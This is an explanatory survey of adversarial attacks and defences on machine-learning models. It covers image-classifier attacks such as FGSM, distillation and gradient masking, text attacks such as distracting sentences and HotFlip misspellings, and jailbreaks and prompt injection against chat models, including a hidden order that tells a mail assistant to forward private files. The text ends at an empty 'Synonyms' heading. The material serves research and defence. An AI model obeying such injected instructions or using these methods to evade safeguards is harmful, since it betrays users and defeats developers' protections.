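# The contest between attackers and defenders in natural language processing, and how closed chat models change it

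## What are attackers and defenders of language models competing over?

Natural language processing is the branch of computing that deals with human language, in tasks such as sorting mail, translating, judging whether a review is favourable and holding a conversation. Most programs for these tasks are machine-learning models, which learn their behaviour from examples. An adversarial attack is an attempt to make such a model fail by carefully choosing its input, and a defence is anything a developer does to prevent that. Researchers have worked on both since at least 2004, when the usual target was the spam filter. They turned mainly to image-recognition models from about 2014, later to newer models that classify text, and increasingly to chat models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

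Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, trained a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, to mark film reviews as positive or negative. It marked one review, which called a film "funny as hell" and ended by recommending it, as positive with 96.72% confidence. When the researchers changed only the word "funny" to "laughable", the classifier marked the review as negative with 74.78% confidence. "Laughable" is more scornful than "funny", but the reviewer also ranks the film among its studio's best, and few human readers would take the altered review as negative.

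An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. Such examples still work on newer classifiers. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) describes a classifier that rated a glowing review positive with 93% confidence, then negative with 58% confidence after word replacements such as "astonishing" for "incredible" and "proficient" for "masterful".

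### What the attacker wants

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. These rules determine whether a one-word swap is a fair attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because nobody can refute a safety claim that doesn't specify which attacks it covers.

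An attacker of an image classifier wants it to give a wrong label, either any wrong label or one chosen in advance. Attacks on text classifiers are similar, though often only one kind of error helps the attacker. A spammer, for example, wants spam marked as ordinary mail. A chat model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of labels, so the attacker wants it to give an answer that the developer wanted it to withhold, or to take an action that the user never asked for, such as sending an e-mail.

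Developers first train a language model to continue text, one token (a word or part of one) at a time, on a very large amount of writing. They then train it on example conversations and human ratings of its answers, so that it will probably refuse certain requests, though it can still produce the forbidden answers.

Many operators add a safety classifier, a separate model that checks the user's message, the chat model's answer or both, and blocks what it judges harmful. An attacker then has to get past both the chat model and the classifier. But the classifier can also block harmless requests, an error called a false positive. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a much cruder filter that blocks statistically improbable text. On average, one version blocked about 6% of ordinary requests and another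 about 9%, which they thought too many for a filter working alone. The defender therefore has to block harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

There are two main ways to attack a chat model, and they differ in who the victim is. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer trained or set it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in text that the model processes. For example, an assistant summarising a person's mail might open a message in which a stranger has written an order to forward private files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, and lists leaked data, deleted files and unauthorised emails among the harms of prompt injection.

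Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the model to an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf. Developers can train a model to prioritize its real instructions, or they can mark which text is data, but the agency sees these measures as adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

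### What the attacker may change and spend

Researchers who study attacks on image models usually allow only small changes to the picture. An attack counts only if the model mislabels the altered picture x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, D measures the distance between the two, and ε is a small number fixed in advance. D is often the largest change to any single pixel, so the attacker may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but defend it as a precise exercise because a model that fails even under it will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions.

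A word can't be changed by a tiny fraction, so *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets the attacker replace each word with any entry from a short list of similar words. The choices multiply across words, so the median review in the standard IMDB collection has 10^31 permitted variants, too many to test one by one.

Deciding which replacements keep the meaning is harder. *HotFlip* (2017), an early attack on text classifiers, gives the example of changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie". This changes the correct answer, so a classifier that changes its answer too has not made a mistake. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, checked their own word-swapping attack by asking people to label a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews. The labels for the two versions agreed in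 92% of cases. In some of the other 8%, the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

This constraint mostly doesn't apply to chat models. Jain and colleagues observe that no human inspects what a user types into a chat model, so an attacker gains little by making the attack invisible, and its length is limited only by how much text the model accepts. They propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

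*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) divides an attacker's budget into queries, computing power and time. One to five gradient computations (calculations of how each small change to the input would shift the output) can be enough to attack an image classifier. For a text classifier behind a paid service, Li and Yang (2022) estimated in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* that each adversarial example would cost 50 cents to a dollar, assuming about 1,000 queries each. They added that so many queries might alert the operator. By learning from failed queries, they cut one attack on film reviews from 6,493 queries per review to 212. For chat models, Jain and colleagues gave their simulated attacker 513,000 model evaluations.

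Researchers disagree about whether a defence is worth having if it only makes attacks more expensive. Jain and colleagues think it is, because real attackers have limited money. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences for image classifiers, argues that robustness has not increased if an attack takes ten seconds where it used to take one. The value of added expense probably depends on the harm. It may deter a petty fraudster, but it means little where a single success does lasting damage and the attacker can wait.

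### What the attacker knows

Attackers differ most in what they can see of the system. Four levels of access cover most cases, and Nasr and colleagues use the first three.

| Access | What the attacker gets | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The whole model, including its gradients | An open-weight model, which anyone can download |
| Output scores | The answer, plus the probability of each label or token | A text classifier that reports its confidence |
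| Text only | The written answer | A closed model, which a company offers only through its app or programming interface |
| Blocked or not blocked | Only whether the request got through | A safety classifier in front of a chat model |

The first level is white-box access. The other three are forms of query access, or black-box access, in which the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In the film-review attack, which needed only output scores, Ren and colleagues tried synonyms and kept the ones that most reduced the classifier's confidence in the right label. Grey-box access falls between white-box and black-box access. The attacker knows some parts of the system, such as its general design, but not others, such as the weights or the filters.

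In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The modern form of this rule, which security engineers call Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Many people know a system's design, any of them can leak it, and it is hard to replace, whereas a key is small and easy to change.

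Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by sending queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed set of random numbers added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. The weights of a closed model fit this standard poorly, since replacing them means training again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* is more lenient about secret weights, but it requires any convincing threat model to at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries.

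Jain and colleagues think that full white-box access is too strict a test for chat models. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's weights private, and anyone who obtained a model's weights could train away its refusals without needing a jailbreak. They would aim for defences that work while the weights and filters stay secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) objects that a system built on secrecy loses all its protection when the secret gets out. The value of such defences therefore depends largely on how much an attacker can do without knowing the secrets.

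Another reason to assume a well-informed attacker is that the attacker moves after the defender. A published defence is fixed, so attackers can read how it works, study it for as long as they like and try again after each failure. The defender has to stop every attack, because the attacker needs only one that works. Ordinary testing helps very little against attackers, who do not pick inputs at random. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

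Researchers distinguish static attacks from adaptive ones. A static attack reuses a fixed set of inputs whatever the defence, while an adaptive attack uses inputs designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues find static tests of very limited use because existing attacks were tuned on earlier defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. Many defences for image models looked sound in static tests but failed once attackers adapted, and Nasr and colleagues report the same of 12 defences for language models.

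### What counts as a success

Researchers report the results as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of target requests, that succeed under a stated scoring rule. Counting attempts gives very different figures from counting requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate normally counts requests, despite its name. If an attacker sends one forbidden request fifty times and gets an answer once, that request can score as a success. The judge that does the scoring may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

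An invented example shows how much the choice of judge and the number of tries matter. A tester has 100 forbidden requests. For each request, the chat model refuses seven times in ten on average, answers once, and wanders off the subject twice. A strict judge passes only real answers, while a lenient judge passes any reply without a refusal phrase. The tester sends each request either once or five times and counts it as a success if any reply passes.

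| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| One try per request | 10% | 30% |
| Five tries per request | 41% | 83% |

The model is the same in all four cells. The bottom row comes from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries that each succeed with probability p. For the strict judge that is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 0.41. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1% chance of success per try grows to about 60% over 90 tries.

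Some published comparisons of jailbreaks are misleading because they give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method got 392 replies per request and the older one got only one. They also sent plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a small open-weight model from Meta, 50 times each at a setting that makes replies highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

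The method of judging success can affect the measured success rate even more than the number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues translated forbidden requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and sent them to three small open-weight models. Checking the replies for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 96.0%, while having a language model score whether they were specific and convincing gave 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 replies they examined only translated the request back into English. The stricter method wasn't independently validated either, so 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate, but the 96.0% plainly doesn't measure how often the models gave harmful answers.

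A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still rank them wrongly. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The reported rate is then, on average, t·a + f·(1 − a). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If t is 0.9 and f is 0.3 for the first model, it scores 60%. If t is 0.76 and f is 0.16 for the second, it scores 46% and looks safer. The choice of requests can also distort the reported rate. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, the same researchers found a question asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it did not violate the companies' usage policies under any reasonable reading, yet it counted towards the success rate.

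## How did the contest over image classifiers go?

The contest over image classifiers is easier to follow than the one over language. An image classifier gives one label, so it is easy to tell whether an attack worked. Researchers also soon settled on a few ways to limit how much an attacker may change the image. Most researchers assumed the attacker had white-box access, which is the hardest condition for a defender.

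Attackers and defenders tested on three main collections of images. MNIST holds 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes. ImageNet, the hardest, has photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2017 the best classifiers correctly labelled over 99% of MNIST test images and about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images.

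### The first attacks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes people can hardly see can make a deep neural network mislabel an image. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. An attacker could therefore build an attack on one model and use it on another, which is now called a transfer attack.

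Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether increasing its value would raise or lower the loss. The method moves every pixel by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss.

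Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8. Three pixels have the values 100, 40 and 252, and their gradients are +0.02, −0.001 and +0.3. The step moves them to 108, 32 and 260. No pixel can be brighter than 255, so the attacker cuts the last value back to 255. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes this correction as part of the method. The second pixel moves as far as the first, although it matters much less, because the attacker gains nothing by leaving part of the allowance unused.

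Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect by arguing that neural networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so tiny changes to many pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. If values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 8/255 is about 0.031. With an average gradient size of 0.01 (an invented figure), changing one value by that much adds about 0.0003 to the loss, and changing all of them adds about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the loss by about 0.02.

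The attack took little computation. On MNIST, with an ε of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This ε is large, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them. On ImageNet, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, was enough to change the label a network gave to a photograph.

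Goodfellow and colleagues also trained the network on altered images with their correct labels as a defense. Its error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they had trained and tested with the same one-step attack. Attackers soon began to take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back inside the limit whenever a step took it outside. This method, projected gradient descent, has been the standard white-box attack ever since, and it can still fool a network that resists one big step.

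### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) reported a defence that seemed far stronger. An attack that alters a few pixels succeeded 95.89% of the time on MNIST without the defence and 0.45% of the time with it. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%.

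The defence changes the last stage of the classifier. A network first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, and it can include a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
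2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. For one digit these might be 80% for a seven and 20% for a one.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at temperature 100.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

Papernot and colleagues thought that training the second network on the recorded probabilities would make it learn a smoother function, so that small changes to the image would have little effect on its output. Their measurements seemed to support this, since the gradients that attackers relied on shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

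In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the gradients had shrunk simply because the logits had grown. In step 3, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate. The average size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Step 4 removes the division but leaves the large logits.

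If a classifier gives two labels logits of 5 and 1, the softmax turns them into probabilities of about 98% and 2%, and a small change to the image visibly shifts those probabilities. If the logits are 500 and 100, the second label's probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers these networks use and rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

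Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by 100 again before computing the gradient. This restores the gradient without changing which label the network picks. With two smaller adjustments, their attack made the network give a chosen wrong label for 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of digits against an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation had made the network harder to fool.

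In the same month, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method. That was true. It still did so after the division by 100, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. But in August Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced attacks that avoid the softmax altogether. For a target label t, the basic version looks for an image x′ that minimises

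‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the logits Z and shrinks as the target label's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, until the target leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. These attacks succeeded on every image tested, against both distilled and ordinary networks. Across distillation temperatures from 1 to 100, the amount of change the attacker needed had almost no correlation with the temperature (−0.05).

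Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients, so hiding them more thoroughly would not have saved it. They altered digits until an ordinary network misclassified them by a large margin κ, then showed them to the distilled network. At a κ of 40 nearly all of them fooled it, whereas a κ of 20 was enough for attacks to transfer between two ordinary networks.

### Detecting altered images

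Since nobody could make classifiers label altered images correctly, researchers tried to detect and reject such images instead, proposing ten methods in seven papers within about a year. Some methods trained a second network to tell natural images from altered ones, and others looked for statistical oddities or blurred the image before classifying it.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors. Six did much worse than their designers had believed against a strong attack, even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present. When the attacker knew the detector, five gave no protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images like MNIST digits.

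One of the methods added an eleventh label, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained the network to use it. It caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner then ran their attack on the new network as if it were an ordinary classifier with eleven labels, and succeeded every time. The altered digits were only about 10% further from the originals than those that fooled the undefended network. On CIFAR-10, which the method's designers had not claimed it covered, it couldn't catch 70% of attacks without also rejecting 40% of natural images.

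Combining detectors did not help much either. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed simplifying an image, such as by reducing its number of colours, and rejecting it if this changed the classifier's output too much. Two months later, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) described attacks that beat the simplifications, individually and combined, as well as a separate ensemble of detectors. An attacker can usually satisfy several weak tests at once by adding a term for each to the quantity the attack minimises.

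### Gradient masking

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients from the attacker but leaves the weakness in place. Gradient masking turned out to be common. In early 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical proof. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

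Some defences put a step into the network that has no usable gradient. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes nothing in the row and occasionally flips a digit. The attacker runs the real encoding when computing the network's answer but uses a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps. The designers combined the encoding with training on attacks and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and the new attack reduced that to 30%.

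Other defences added randomness. One resized and padded each ImageNet picture at random before classifying it, so that a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use against the next. Its designers dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

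PixelDefend cleaned each picture with a second model that ran many times in succession. Gradients computed back through such a long chain shrink towards zero or grow out of control, so the designers thought an attack through the whole chain was impractical. Because the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, the attackers computed the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 46% to 9%.

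Most of these failures had left signs in the defenders' own results. With thermometer encoding, altered images made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left it at 80%. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the defended model and should never do worse than one without it, so the designers' attack must have been weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs of a weak attack: one large step beats many small ones, random guessing finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss, or allowing much larger changes to the image barely raises the attacker's success.

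### Why adversarial training survived

The other two defences in the study both trained on attacks, and the researchers could not push either far below its reported accuracy. The more important one comes from Madry and colleagues. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss ℓ on the training data as small as possible:

θ* = arg min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ ℓ(x; y; F_θ) ]

F_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over training images x with labels y. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

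θ* = arg min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ ∈ [−ε, ε]ᴺ} ℓ(x + δ; y; F_θ) ]

For each image, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any change δ can cause if it moves none of the N pixel values by more than ε. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Madry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. For each batch of training images, the program attacks the current network, replaces the images with the altered ones, and adjusts the weights to classify those correctly. It uses the updated network to attack the next batch.

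Distillation and thermometer encoding made it harder for an attacker to search for images that fool the network, but left those images largely where they were. Adversarial training leaves the search easy and tries to ensure that it finds little. An attacker's gradients still work, but they lead to images like those on which the network has already trained. Madry and colleagues also attacked their own model hard and ran the checks that expose masking, so the accuracy they published was modest and realistic. Under the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, the network kept about 47% accuracy. A variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% under half that limit, close to the 16% that its designers had reported. These were the only two of the nine defences whose published figures roughly held, though failing to break a defence does not prove that nobody can.

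Adversarial training with a seven-step inner attack needs about eight gradient computations for each weight update, instead of one. Early attempts to train this way on ImageNet struggled. It also protects mainly against the type of change used in training, so a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains much less against attacks that spread the change differently.

Adversarial training is also only as good as the attack used in training. The thermometer-encoded network had trained against a weak attack designed for the encoding, and its 30% accuracy under attack was well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

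### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks had grown from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences to cover different ideas, without favouring easy targets, and broke or seriously weakened every one. They reported on every defence they selected. The designers of all but one acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply to the first message.

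One defence, k-winners-take-all, masked gradients deliberately. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. The designers tested it with gradient-based attacks, which the jumps mislead, and with transfer attacks from a separately trained copy, which are often weak. They left out attacks that query the network directly and use only its outputs. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the loss gradient around each image by averaging over 20,000 random nearby points, which smooths out the jumps. Their attack cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the version combined with adversarial training from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

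A second defence combined many networks so that one could correct another's mistakes, as error-correcting codes repair a garbled message. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a limit of about 8/255. They also reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. That was a warning sign, because such an attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label correctly more than about one time in ten. The accuracy stayed high because a sequence of operations at the end of the network, which should have cancelled out, made the arithmetic unstable. Once the attackers removed these operations and used a better-behaved loss, accuracy dropped below 20%, and a few standard refinements brought it under 5%.

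A detector called The Odds are Odd relied on altered images reacting more strongly to random noise than natural ones do. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Existing attacks produced images that reacted oddly, either because they stopped just past the boundary between two labels or because they pushed the model to extreme confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. After they also accounted for the noise in their attack, the detector caught none of their altered images.

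Breaking these defences needed no new tools. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier one, without working out what attack their own required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. They said some of the ideas behind the defences might still help a little if properly tested.

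### A standard test and a slow climb

In 2020, Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, to give researchers the common test they still lacked. Two of the attacks are refined forms of projected gradient descent, one looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and one only queries the model, which helps expose masked gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same year, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) used the suite on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, 100 steps per attack and 5 restarts.

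AutoAttack computes new images for each model, so it is much stronger than a fixed set of inputs. But its procedure doesn't change with the defence, and by the reasoning of Tramèr and colleagues, a good score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The score is most reliable for adversarially trained networks, which don't interfere with the attacker's gradients, and less reliable for unusual designs.

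The network of Madry and colleagues scores about 44%, slightly below the 47% measured in 2018. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74%, roughly three points above the previous best, by adversarially training a much larger network with many artificially generated images. Their network labelled about 94% of unaltered images correctly. Robust accuracy had risen by some 30 points since Madry, mostly because researchers applied more computing power and data to the same basic method, but changes that a person would barely notice still lowered the network's accuracy by about 20 points.

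People do not score 100% on such images either. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small test that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because a few altered pictures no longer clearly show their original subject. Their projections for larger networks and training sets level off at about the same figure. If they are right, the remaining gap is about 16 points rather than 26, but they thought closing it by scale alone would be impractical.

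### How long the defences lasted

| Defence | Published | Broken | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | November 2015 | July 2016 | 8 months |
| Ten detection methods | Year to May 2017 | May 2017 | Up to about a year |
| Feature squeezing | April 2017 | June 2017 | 2 months |
| Seven ICLR defences (one broken only partially) | April–May 2018 | February 2018 | Broken before the conference |
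| Sparse Fourier transform, a filter that compresses each image | December 2018 | February 2020 | 14 months |
| The Odds are Odd | June 2019 | By February 2020 | 8 months at most |
| Error-correcting codes | December 2019 | February 2020 | 2 months |
| k-winners-take-all | April 2020 | February 2020 | Broken before the conference |

From 2018 on, the publication dates are those of the conferences. Designers often post their papers online months earlier, so some of these defences had been public for longer than the table shows. The times also depend on when a capable attacker examined each defence. The sparse Fourier filter lasted longest, at 14 months, probably because attackers had little interest in it. Its designers had never tested it against an adaptive attack. When Tramèr and colleagues ran a known attack through the filter, the attack needed to change 14.8 pixels in a typical digit,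 compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

In 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* blamed this record on researchers who chased better scores without rigorous tests. It noted that many defences fell to attacks that already existed when the defences were published, and found that they added little measurable progress. That seems right for the defences in the table, though the rise from 44% to 74% shows that the field advanced where its measurements were sound.

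### What certified defences prove

Every figure so far comes from attacks, so a better attack could lower it. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change to a given image within a stated limit alters the label the network gives it. Attacks give an upper bound on a network's true accuracy under that limit, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack within the limit fools a network on 30% of test images, and a proof covers 40% of the images, all correctly labelled, the network's true accuracy under the limit is between 40% and 70%.

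Computing the exact answer is extremely hard for most realistic networks, so researchers use approximations or probability. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known probabilistic method, randomized smoothing, in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If the top label wins a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up a share p_B, the result cannot change for any alteration smaller than

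R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the noise strength, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. R is measured as the straight-line distance between two images, with each colour value as a coordinate from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, a top share of 90% and a runner-up share of 10%, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The guarantee holds because a small shift of the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes.

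The defender can classify only a limited number of noisy copies, so the vote shares are estimates. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 copies of each image to certify it, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. More noise gives a larger R but makes pictures harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images as both correctly labelled and safe from any change smaller than 0.5. That is a very small distance. Changing each of a picture's roughly 150,000 colour values by one brightness step, which nobody would notice, is a change of about 1.5.

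*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reports the same difficulties for certified defences in general. Most did not scale to large datasets or took a lot of computation to run, and the robustness they guarantee is still far from the robustness that the best attacks suggest. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right, and it covers only the kind of change it describes, so it gives no protection against an attacker who makes a different kind, such as rotating the picture or pasting a sticker on it.

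## How did attack and defence develop for text models before chat assistants?

Researchers who attacked image classifiers could make changes too small for anyone to notice. Any change to a text is visible, so those who turned to language models around 2017 needed other ways to alter an input without altering the right answer. They added sentences, misspelled words, swapped synonyms and put short phrases in front of a text. Defenders adapted adversarial training and mathematical guarantees from work on images, and tried a few ideas that only make sense for words.

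### Distracting sentences

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked models that answer questions about a passage. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, where each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. The best model scored 84.7 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and people scored 91.2.

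The attack adds one sentence to the end of the passage and leaves the original text and the question unchanged. To write that sentence, a program first changes what the question asks by swapping names and numbers for similar ones and other words for their opposites. It then picks a fake answer of the right type and combines it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the real answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the passage named John Elway. The added sentence gave the jersey number of a quarterback called Jeff Dean in an invented "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model answered "Jeff Dean".

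An attack that tried up to five added sentences per question, and kept the one that hurt the model most, cut the average F1 score of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding a single sentence chosen at random, with no access to the model, still cut the average of four models from about 76 to about 43. Ten words of gibberish, which the attackers found by sending thousands of queries per question, cut that four-model average to 6.7. The random sentence lowered people's scores only from 92.6 to 89.2.

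Jia and Liang contrasted their reading models with image classifiers, which fail under attack because they are oversensitive to changes that don't matter. The reading models were too stable, and treated a sentence that shared words with the question as if it answered the question. Later researchers mostly used this finding to build harder tests. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) lists one with more varied distractors, meant to stop models from learning superficial clues, and SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

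### Misspellings

*HotFlip* attacked a classifier that reads text one character at a time and sorts news items into world, sports, business and science. The attacker has white-box access. The model represents each character as a row of zeros with a single one marking which character it is, so the gradient gives a number for every character that could stand in that position. The estimated rise in the loss J from changing character a to character b is

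∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

With a 70-character alphabet, there are 13,800 ways to replace one character in a 200-character news item. An attacker without gradients would have to try them one by one, whereas one gradient computation ranks them all. In one news item, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the model's label from world news, at 57% confidence, to science, at 95%.

The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of test items even when the classifier had to give the wrong label at least 90% confidence. With a 50% threshold, the attack changed about 4% of the characters on average. Human readers' median accuracy at sorting the items fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%. The method did poorly on a classifier that reads whole words. When the researchers required each new word to match the original's part of speech and have a similar meaning, they could create only 41 examples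 with one or two changes, from 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

A spelling checker can catch many misspellings before the text reaches the classifier, so most later attackers swapped whole words instead.

### Synonyms

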